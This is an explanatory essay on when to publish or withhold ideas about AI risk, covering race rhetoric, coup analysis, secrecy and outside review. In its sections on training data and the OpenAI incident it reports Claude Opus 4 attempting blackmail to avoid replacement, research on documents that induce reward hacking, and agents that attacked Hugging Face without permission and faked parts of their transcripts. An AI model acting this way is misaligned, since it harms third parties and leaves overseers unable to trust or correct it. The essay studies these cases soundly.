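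This mechanism also mattered more when few people took AGI seriously. One commenter on a critique of the AI safety movement recalled avoiding public posts about AI for this reason and approaching people privately instead. The commenter admitted they might not have achieved much, but "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen". That worry was reasonable in 2010, when an essay might have introduced a future founder to the idea, but it is much less reasonable now that the largest technology companies are all trying to build AGI. Private conversations weren't a reliable precaution, since Thiel's link to DeepMind began with a meeting at an event.

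### Talk of a race

A writer can do harm by persuading a government that a rival is close to building AI that would give the rival a decisive advantage. The government may then cut its safety tests to catch up. If the rival notices and does the same, each government can point to the other's reaction as proof that the race is real.

Critics have made this complaint about *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China, and that the American government would end up running a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He did worry, like Bostrom, that a close race would squeeze out safety work, and he wanted the United States to have a lead big enough to use some of it for that work. He thought an international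 treaty was unlikely to hold.

This responds to the worry that a close race would be unsafe. It does much less to address the worry that announcing a plan to win would make the race closer, because China could read the essays too. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists "Situational Awareness and race dynamics?" and credits the suggestion to the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. Other critics objected that Aschenbrenner made cooperation seem naive by treating AI as a contest between states rather than a danger they share.

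In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had come out five months earlier, but the timing doesn't prove that it influenced the commission. The two governments were already competing over AI. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

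*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, treats a race as the thing to avoid. In one of its two endings, the leading American company presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and misaligned AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down. The report describes itself as a forecast, does not recommend everything in the better ending, and invites readers to write alternative scenarios. Even so, both endings depend on a close contest with China, and a reader could remember that contest but forget the warning against racing.

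J.D. Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Vance seems to have held his views about racing before he read *AI 2027*, so his answer is weak evidence for critics' fear that it would encourage powerful readers to race. In February, before it came out, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

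Another reader had the opposite reaction. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the scenario, mentions telling "lots of people to read it", and argues that paths through superintelligence currently look doomed. These are only two readers, but their reactions suggest that people interpret a scenario through what they already believe, which limits both the harm and the good it can do.

A more general worry is that governments turn important technologies into weapons. One critic of the AI safety movement argued in 2025 that if its campaigners convinced the US government that AI was the key to humanity's future, the government would drive AI development for military purposes. A commenter replied that public money would do more for safety than for capabilities, because the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on building more capable AI, so only safety spending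 could grow a hundredfold. The numbers are rough, and the reply holds only if a frightened government would want to spend the money on safety. A government that is mainly frightened of China might spend nearly all of it on speeding up AI development.

The clearest historical precedent is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. But the false claim had helped to create political support for a build-up, and the Kennedy administration still enlarged the American missile force.

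The episode is a reason to be careful about claiming that a rival is ahead, but not obviously a reason to say less about AI in general. Officials had secret information about Soviet missiles throughout, and secrecy made the exaggerations harder to refute. Talk of a race is most dangerous when the writer exaggerates the rival's progress, presents winning as the solution, and reaches people who control budgets. An essay that accurately reports that a rival is two years behind could slow a race.

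### Analysis that informs the people it warns about

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The people best placed to do that are heads of state, senior officials and leaders of AI companies, and some of them were bound to read the report.

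The paper appeared anyway, on the open web and under its authors' names. It makes recommendations to AI developers and governments, and says that protections have to be in place before AI systems can give serious help to a coup, so preparation should start now. This is a good reason to reach many people early. The protections also depend on engineers, board members, legislators and soldiers, who can't watch for a danger that nobody has described to them. As long as nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, almost everyone has an interest in limits on whoever does. Once one group is ahead, its members will have less interest in agreeing to those limits.

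Specialists in biological risks often recommend more caution. In one exchange about catastrophic risks, a biosecurity researcher argued that the people who need to know about a biological danger are usually few and easy to identify, so someone who discovers one can tell them directly. The researcher thought publishing it more widely would add little benefit and a lot of risk, and suggested as a rule of thumb disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

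For coups, this rule can favour publication. The obvious people to brief privately would be company heads and national leaders, who also have the best opportunity to misuse the information. A private briefing might inform a plotter while leaving potential resisters ignorant. Publishing reaches both, and the resisters are much more numerous. The rule is still a reason to write more about warning signs and safeguards than about how a plot would work, since those are more useful to people guarding against a coup.

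The best evidence that warnings can give people ideas comes from terrorism. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of the power of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Bostrom calls this effect an attention hazard. Journalists found the memo on a computer they had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. The warnings led al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons project, but it had not produced a usable weapon by the time American forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

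The same warnings would probably have less effect on a president or a chief executive. Such people already know that power is attractive, and they have lawyers, engineers and security advisers who can think about how AI might increase it. But the biosecurity researcher's point that many bad actors are not masterminds, and could pick up an idea they would never have had, also deserves weight. Sometimes having the idea is harder than carrying it out. A detailed account of one country's least-guarded weakness could supply such an idea, though a general warning that AI could concentrate power is unlikely to.

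### AI systems that learn from the discussion

In pretraining, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, much of it from the internet. The collection includes novels about murderous robots, research papers on how AI might deceive people, and essays on AI strategy. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant with particular habits. A model trained on many predictions that AI assistants will misbehave might behave that way when a developer asks it to act as an assistant.

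In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis and asked laboratories to test it. He still called it "pretty hypothetical" when interviewed for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He noted that many kinds of bad behaviour in AI systems closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour, but they may also have been correct, or researchers may look mainly for behaviour they already expect. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations by observing finished models, so they have to change the training text and see what happens.

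Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In an early experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) generated two sets of documents, neither containing demonstrations of reward hacking. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the unfavourable documents and fell to 3.5% after the favourable ones. One of the smaller models showed no increase from the unfavourable documents, and the researchers didn't know why.

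Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Some milder ones, such as slightly more flattery of a user's political views, survived certain kinds of post-training. The team also used a lot of text. Its unfavourable set held about 150 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), although most of the change happened within the first 59 million. Those 59 million tokens are roughly 44 million words, or 4,400 essays of 10,000 words each, all making the same claim about one named model.

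Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by varying the text from the start of training. They built four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more selective material. One model got the ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

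The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios drawn from writing about AI safety and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one in each. One scenario was based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI has to decide whose goals its successor will serve. About two thirds of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so that the researchers could test whether the effects would spread.

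| What the model read | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a fairly small effect. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger one, and only that effect spread to the textbook scenarios. The comparison between the ordinary text and the filtered text is the most relevant to people deciding whether to publish, because it involves things that people wrote. It suggests that existing discussion of AI makes this kind of model somewhat worse. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including science fiction about evil computers and ordinary discussion of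 AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from strategy essays.

Post-training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents about good behaviour. The model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. When they added such documents only late in training, some of the harm persisted.

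These results have serious limits. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, and the researchers made only one version of each model, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Their post-training was also simpler than that of leading companies. O'Brien, one of the co-authors, reports that adding the favourable documents did not protect models that were later trained on examples of risky advice. Follow-up work on a different method has had modestly positive results.

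OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those in the earlier experiment, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents about AI behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted on its own, all three scored about the same on average.

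This is the best evidence so far that the effect fades in realistic use. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The researchers called their results preliminary. All three copies had also been trained on internet text beforehand, so the experiment tested adding more text about AI rather than removing existing text.

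Anthropic has nevertheless blamed internet text for one well-known case of bad behaviour. In a 2025 test, the company let its model Claude Opus 4 discover that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). The model had few options besides accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually attempted blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) noted that models from across the industry sometimes did similar things in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Ars Technica (2026) quoted the company's researchers pointing to science fiction in particular.

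That is an expert opinion about the cause, and an experiment testing the stories' effect would be stronger evidence. Avoiding replacement helps with almost any goal, so a model might use blackmail without imitating a villain. OpenAI's researchers also included a version of the blackmail test. Their copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did worse than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour, as the hypothesis predicts. But it did better than the copy with no extra documents, which the simple version of the hypothesis does not predict.

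In a stronger real example, Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes behaved like a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research during training, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that work. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the behaviour. However, a large set of transcripts in the voice of an AI called Claude is much closer to instructions than an essay about when AGI will arrive is.

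The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has replied to people who said that the scenario could cause the misalignment it described. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and will matter even more as companies spend more on it. It also calls anything the team writes "a drop in the ocean", and adds that companies can remove the offending text from their training data if the problem turns out to be real. Turner himself doubts that self-censorship would matter among trillions of other tokens.

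The argument about post-training is only partly secure, because the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* survived a simple version of post-training. The argument about scale is stronger. That experiment used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about bad behaviour, equivalent to some 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each, and they raised bad choices by at most six percentage points. Effects may not grow in proportion to the amount of text, but a single essay is still very unlikely to matter. The whole field's output could matter more, but if it does, the companies that choose the training data can fix the problem far more easily than thousands of writers can.

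*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that most discussion of how AI could go wrong can stay public, but recommends keeping a danger private if nobody has discussed it publicly before, if it is very hard to spot, or if it would be especially horrific. A reader offered to look into letting forum authors restrict posts to logged-in users, which might keep some posts out of training data without hiding them from human readers. The exception for new ideas is sensible, although a new idea covered in only one essay will also appear least in a model's training data.

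### When an idea is public, imminent or probably wrong

The reply that an idea is already public works best against the charge of revealing technical secrets or helping plotters, provided the people who might misuse the idea already know it. A danger described only in a specialist journal may be new to an amateur who reads a clear summary. The reply is weaker against concerns about talk of a race, because officials may take a claim more seriously each time they hear it. It also doesn't fully answer the worry about training data, since the experiments work by adding more text on familiar themes. A better defence against that worry is that one more essay adds very little.

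Another argument for publishing is that someone else will soon have the same idea. An outsider who thinks of a danger in an afternoon should expect specialists to have thought of it already. If someone less careful is about to publish, it may be better for people to first learn of the danger from a careful account that includes safeguards. But the author should have some evidence that the other person is close to publishing, because she can publish later but can't take an idea back.

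Waiting to speak can also have irreversible effects. If somebody had noticed early on that the programming language C made certain security flaws easy to write, and had persuaded its designers to change it, the world would have avoided decades of insecure software. By the time the danger was obvious, too many people depended on the old code. A strategist who sees a flaw in how companies are starting to deploy AI may likewise have only a few years in which a warning is easy to act on.

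The last general reply is that most new ideas about AI are probably wrong, and wrong ideas are less dangerous to share. This is true of capability insights, but much less true when the harm comes from people believing the idea. The missile gap did not exist, but belief in it helped to justify building more missiles. A forecast that AGI is two years away could attract investors even if it is really twenty years away, and documents about misbehaving AI can affect a model even when researchers made them up.

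## Reasons for secrecy that cannot be shared

All of these replies require people to know what the alleged danger is. *The AI Timelines Scam*, the essay that started the 2019 dispute over timelines, described a case in which outsiders didn't know. An AI organisation said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret because publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. The essay quotes a colleague who, on hearing about this, replied, "Wow, that's a really good lie! A lie that can't be disproven."

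The essay did not name the organisation. One commenter guessed it was MIRI, which had recently begun keeping much of its research private by default. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the essay's description of people who want secrecy might fit some thinkers but was not a fair summary of MIRI.

The colleague exaggerated slightly, because events can count against a forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, the organisation will look wrong. But donors would have to wait a long time, twenty years, for that evidence, and outsiders still won't have seen the organisation's reasoning. Even an accurate date wouldn't show that the reasoning was sound, since the organisation could have been lucky.

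The essay gave two examples of exaggeration attracting funding. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist, predicted in 2009 that researchers could simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project won 1.3 billion euros of European funding but did not achieve this. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was a ten-year attempt to leap ahead in computing. It frightened American companies into forming a research consortium and the Defense Department into starting a large programme. After the project fell short, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues might have overstated the threat to get government money.

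However, both projects explained their plans in public. Hundreds of neuroscientists were able to sign an open letter criticising Markram's project in 2014 because they knew what he was proposing. The examples therefore show that people exaggerate even when critics can answer them, and an organisation with secret reasons has the same temptation to exaggerate but faces fewer critics.

The essay attributed short timelines to motivated reasoning and did not claim that most people who held them were consciously lying. It called it "unlikely, but possible" that some researchers had private evidence. Several commenters thought that "scam" was the wrong word for honest bias. Others pointed out that AI researchers also had a motive to say that AGI was far off, because earlier waves of hype had ended in funding collapses. Incentives are a reason to ask for the evidence, but they don't show whether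 it exists.

### Alice's evidence

The best reply to the essay's defenders was a hypothetical about Alice, an AI researcher who thinks a certain topic in AI strategy is dangerous to discuss. She could be the researcher who believes that X and Y will combine well. Alice accepts the presumption of openness but thinks she has specific evidence that overrides it. Nobody can follow that evidence without first understanding the dangerous idea, so she can't explain her secrecy without revealing the idea.

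An outsider, Bob, sees only that Alice refuses to explain herself. If he already distrusts her, he will probably decide that she is rationalising or lying to gain status. The commenter who invented Alice thought this would be unfair if she is honest and correct, because she would have to choose between releasing something harmful and losing a reputation she deserved. She might avoid the choice by not doing the research. A field with few researchers can't easily spare the ones who find dangerous things.

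This is a good argument against treating secrecy as proof of dishonesty, but a much weaker argument for believing Alice. Bob can respect her silence about X and Y and suspend judgement on her forecast without calling her a liar. The two kinds of trust carry different risks. If he respects her silence and she is wrong about the need for secrecy, the world goes without one idea for a while. If he gives her organisation ten million dollars because of evidence he hasn't seen, other people seeking money have a reason to claim secret evidence too.

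### What Alice can still say

A defender of openness replied that Alice is rarely this stuck. She can describe historical cases or hypothetical situations without revealing technical details. She can also show her evidence to Carol, whom both she and Bob trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous it is. If Alice will do neither, she might still be right, but the defender thought this so unlikely that she should expect her reputation to suffer. The defender thought it likelier that insiders had formed a clique than that they were simply selfish.

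Historical arguments give Bob almost no help in deciding whether to believe Alice when she says she has reasons for secrecy that she cannot share. She can point out that physicists were probably right to keep quiet about nuclear fission during the war, and Bob may come to think that dangerous ideas are more common than he had supposed. That may lead him to take such claims more seriously in general, but someone with no evidence could make the same argument.

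Carol can help with that, if someone like her exists. Another participant doubted that the field had any generally trusted arbiters, and noted that people often trust someone like Carol because of private information of their own, such as having met her and found her sensible. The defender answered that Alice and Bob only need one person they both trust, not someone everyone trusts. That would be enough to settle a disagreement between two colleagues, but an organisation trying to convince the public has to satisfy millions of people, most of whom have never met anyone who has seen the evidence.

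Alice has another option that the participants did not discuss. She could write down her reasons and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document (a short code that reveals nothing useful about the text but matches no other text anyone could find). This wouldn't help Bob decide what to believe today, but once the danger has passed, Alice could release the document and anyone could check that the fingerprint matches. The match would prove that she had those reasons when she published the fingerprint, and people who were bluffing would have no such document to release.

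Giving only some of the reasons for secrecy can mislead readers more than giving none. Suppose Alice has five reasons for keeping a discussion private and can safely state three. Readers may assume those are her only reasons, refute them, and conclude that she has no case. The participant who raised this problem thought that saying only that the reasons as a whole favoured privacy would mislead people less, but that would give readers nothing to examine. It would be better for Alice to state the three reasons and add that she has two others, and that the three alone would not have persuaded her.

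Even that can be difficult, because admitting to a secret can do the damage the secret was meant to prevent. The same participant gave the example of a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and censors her opinions in case a future employer dislikes them. If she announces under her own name that she is hiding her views on a subject, the employer learns that she has something to hide.

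Silence also distorts public debate. Suppose Alice worries that terrorists will turn to biological weapons, and someone publishes an article saying that such weapons are too hard to use. Her most convincing rebuttal would be a set of instructions, so she says nothing, and readers may assume that no good rebuttal exists. *The AI Timelines Scam* gives a small example of this effect. It says that it would have been a substantially different post, or not written at all, if the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had seemed sound. Readers who see only the arguments that people felt free to publish should expect them to lean towards reassurance. But they can't tell by how much, and nobody should win an argument just by hinting at a dangerous reply.

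### How far to trust a claim of secrecy

Bob can put rough numbers on his problem with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence arrives. It compares how often that evidence appears when the hypothesis is true with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. Suppose that researchers suspect 1,000 ideas of being hazardous and that 20% of them really are. Suppose also that researchers claim to need secrecy for 90% of the real hazards and 30% of the unreal ones, whether from honest error, bias or dishonesty. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. The probability that a hazard is real, given that somebody claims secrecy, is

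(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

Alice's claim has more than doubled the probability that the hazard is real, so Bob was wrong if he thought it wasn't evidence. But she is still more likely to be mistaken or lying than right. Unreal hazards are so much more common than real ones that there are 240 unjustified claims and only 180 justified ones.

Now suppose Carol inspects the evidence and confirms 80% of the 180 justified claims (144) and 10% of the 240 unjustified ones (24). Her confirmation raises the probability that a claim is justified to 144/168, or 86%. If she declines to confirm it, the probability falls to 14%.

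This depends heavily on Carol's independence. She may be an old friend of Alice's, or may owe her reputation to the same forecasts. If such a reviewer confirms 90% of real hazards and 60% of unreal ones, her approval raises the probability only to 53%. Her refusal would lower it to 16%, almost as far as a fair reviewer's would, because a friend who won't confirm the claim has probably found something badly wrong with it.

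| What Bob knows | Real hazards left | Unreal hazards left | Probability that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody suspects a hazard | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Alice also claims secrecy | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| A fair reviewer confirms her claim | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| A biased reviewer confirms it | 162 | 144 | 53% |
| A reviewer equally likely to be fair or biased confirms it | 153 | 84 | 65% |
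| At least one of three fair reviewers confirms it, and Alice doesn't mention the others | 179 | 65 | 73% |

The last row assumes that the three reviewers make mistakes independently. Each of them is fair, but Alice can keep asking until someone agrees with her, which makes the confirmation weaker evidence. She can avoid this by telling Bob who the reviewer will be before the review begins. Confirmation is also weaker if the reviewer shares all her assumptions, because that person will tend to make the same mistakes as her.

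The numbers also help with the dispute about punishing Alice. Suppose people start to penalise anyone who claims secrecy without proof, and claims fall from 30% to 10% for unreal hazards and from 90% to 60% for real ones. Each claim is then more likely to be true, at 60%, but researchers keep quiet about 60 fewer real hazards, and some of those ideas will be published. Whether the penalty is worth it depends on how bad the hazards are and how much harm the 160 discouraged false claims would have done. It probably is worth it if the hazards are moderate, but clearly not if one of the 60 could kill millions of people.

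Bob also doesn't need to be sure before he acts. One participant in 2019 made a similar point about short timelines, saying that a 5% chance of having Lyme disease is enough to justify doing something about it. A 43% chance that an idea is dangerous easily justifies not posting it on a forum, but it may be far too low to justify a national policy, which would burden many people who can't check Alice's evidence.

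### When a refusal gives the secret away

Any evidence that persuades Bob that Alice has a real secret may also persuade a rival laboratory and lead it to start looking for the secret.

The American government had this problem with the hydrogen bomb. In 1978 Howard Morland, an activist opposed to nuclear weapons, set out to discover how the bomb worked and publish the answer. He hoped that exposing its last secret would encourage citizens to question official statements about nuclear weapons. He got most of his information from easily available sources, and found the most helpful drawings in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. He also interviewed former weapons scientists, sometimes using terms he didn't understand to see how they responded.

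A draft of his article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, reached the Department of Energy through a professor who disapproved of the project. The department asked the magazine not to publish and, in March 1979, obtained a court order to stop it. Government lawyers argued that the article probably drew on classified sources. Even if it didn't, they said, the law treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Their case weakened when it emerged that an encyclopedia for students had already printed some of the material. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published another amateur's account of the design. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

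Before the lawsuit, Morland's design was one outsider's guess. The government's attempt to suppress it convinced many people that it was at least partly correct, although nobody without access to the secrets knows how much of it is. Officials normally avoid confirming a design in this way by refusing to comment on leaked nuclear secrets. If they refuse to comment on both correct and silly designs, readers can't use their silence to tell which is which.

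An AI laboratory could copy that policy by refusing to discuss its reasons for withholding any paper. But Bob would then learn no more than rivals do, and he would again suspect that the secrets don't exist. Alice can only partly avoid this conflict. Carol could report privately to the few people who need to make a decision, or vouch for a large batch of withheld work without saying which items worried her. Alice should also be vague about the subject, since a rival could learn what to read from an objection to a particular article.

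### Mixed motives at Google DeepMind

Bob also has to consider that Alice may have several reasons for secrecy and her employer may have others. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former researchers told the newspaper that the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead.

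The new rules were strictest for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez and Mora describe a six-month embargo on papers that Google considers strategic. They explain that Google might want an embargo because OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..."

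If DeepMind had called such a paper dangerous, it could have meant dangerous to the world, to Google's profits, or to both. The reason for blocking other papers is easier to infer. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management also blocked comparisons that made Gemini, Google's family of AI models, look bad. It is hard to see how a poor test score could help someone cause a disaster. A company that uses the same review process to hide both embarrassing and dangerous results will find it harder to convince people that any particular result is dangerous.

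A third group of papers could support either interpretation. The review reportedly stopped some research on weaknesses in other companies' models, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies. An account of how to break a rival's safeguards could help criminals, which is a legitimate reason to delay publication until the rival has fixed the problem. But the reason reported in the press was that DeepMind did not want to appear hostile.

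DeepMind acknowledged to the *Financial Times* that its policy had changed, but said it still shared a great deal of research. The reports rely mostly on anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company. Researchers who lose publications have their own reasons to dislike the rules, and one current or former researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer". The chief executive of Iris.ai warned that the restrictions would slow down science, but Iris.ai benefits when other people publish.

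Bad motives don't prove that the secrecy does harm. If Bostrom is right that sharing scientific ideas makes the race to build AI closer, then a six-month embargo might make the world slightly safer even if Google imposed it purely for money. That argument doesn't justify the embargo on unflattering comparisons, which leaves customers and regulators worse informed about systems they already use. So Bob should ask what kind of information a company is withholding before he speculates about its motives.

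Individuals can leave the public in the same position. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own AI company, declined to share his thoughts on how researchers would get to human-level AI. The post assumes that he was protecting a commercial advantage, and asks what the public should make of someone who says that superintelligence is within reach but won't say how. Sutskever's record as a researcher is a reason to take his opinion seriously, but it doesn't let the public check whether he is right.

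### An outside investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed recent attempt to use someone like Carol followed a hacking incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them began communicating without permission and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI published its own report the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the findings and what the company still had not disclosed.

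The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed in advance to answer seven questions, such as what the agents had been told to do and whether they had tried to hide their actions. They had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the company's plans to prevent another. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more than this. The table compares the access METR received with the access it has asked for, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

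| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that accounted for the rest |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
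| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had locked away the research model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. It did share transcripts, starting with about 285 that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators complained that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 chosen by a broader search. The investigators then randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. This technique is useful for any outside reviewer who wants to check whether the host has shared everything without having to take the host's word for it.

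The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

OpenAI had considerable control over what Wijk and colleagues published. They could describe the general terms of their work, but the company could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone.

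The public report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. This partly solves the problem of Alice's five reasons. Readers can't see the missing passages, but someone who has seen them has told readers whether they matter to the conclusions. This is not quite what Carol was supposed to do, because the investigators vouched for the completeness of their account but did not certify that publishing the missing material would harm anyone except OpenAI.

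METR, the Carol in this case, had some incentive to go easy on OpenAI. It took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. Its staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A reviewer who wanted to please OpenAI could have written something much gentler than METR's report, which included estimates that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

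One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law might have to require this. Legal powers would make Carol less dependent on Alice's goodwill and remove METR's worry about discouraging future invitations, since investigators wouldn't need them. But a government investigator may have other loyalties, and Bob might not trust the government either.

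In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors agreed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a project for months and might notice whether an incident was part of a pattern, which METR's investigators had no mandate to examine. Like any reviewer, though, she would be less useful if the company could choose her, limit her questions and edit her findings.

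She might also become less independent the longer she stayed. Someone who eats lunch with the staff every day for two years may drift from confirming 10% of unfounded claims towards confirming 60%. Fixed terms would help, as would paying her from a fund that the company doesn't control. An advantage of a long stay over a six-day visit is that some of the secrets she vouched for will eventually come out. Outsiders could then count how often she was right and use that record in place of the guesses in Bob's calculation.

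## Deciding case by case

Someone who has seen Alice's evidence still has to decide whether she should publish it. In *Needed* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked her colleagues to agree on guidelines for such decisions. One commenter doubted that anybody could write a comprehensive policy in advance.

To write a general policy, somebody would have to list the kinds of result researchers might produce and decide what to do with each. But a new insight is, almost by definition, one that nobody expected, so it may be missing from the list. The commenter concluded that someone who examines the details of a result will do better than someone who applies a policy written before the result existed. This was a quick opinion, formed after setting a ten-minute timer to think about guidelines, but it is the main argument for case-by-case judgement.

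In 2016, a committee listing dangerous kinds of AI research might have included autonomous weapons, hacking tools and fake video, but probably not machine translation. A year later, Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. Its main results were better translations, so the list wouldn't have covered it.

However, examining a result closely helps only if the danger is visible in the details. An expert who read "Attention Is All You Need" closely in 2017 would probably have approved it too, because it described an efficient way to translate English into German and gave little sign of what other people would build with it.

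The argument is also weaker against rules about the form of a result than against rules about its subject. A rule such as "Never publish an untried way of combining known methods" covers X and Y even if whoever wrote it had never heard of either. But it would also block many harmless combinations that someone judging case by case might allow.

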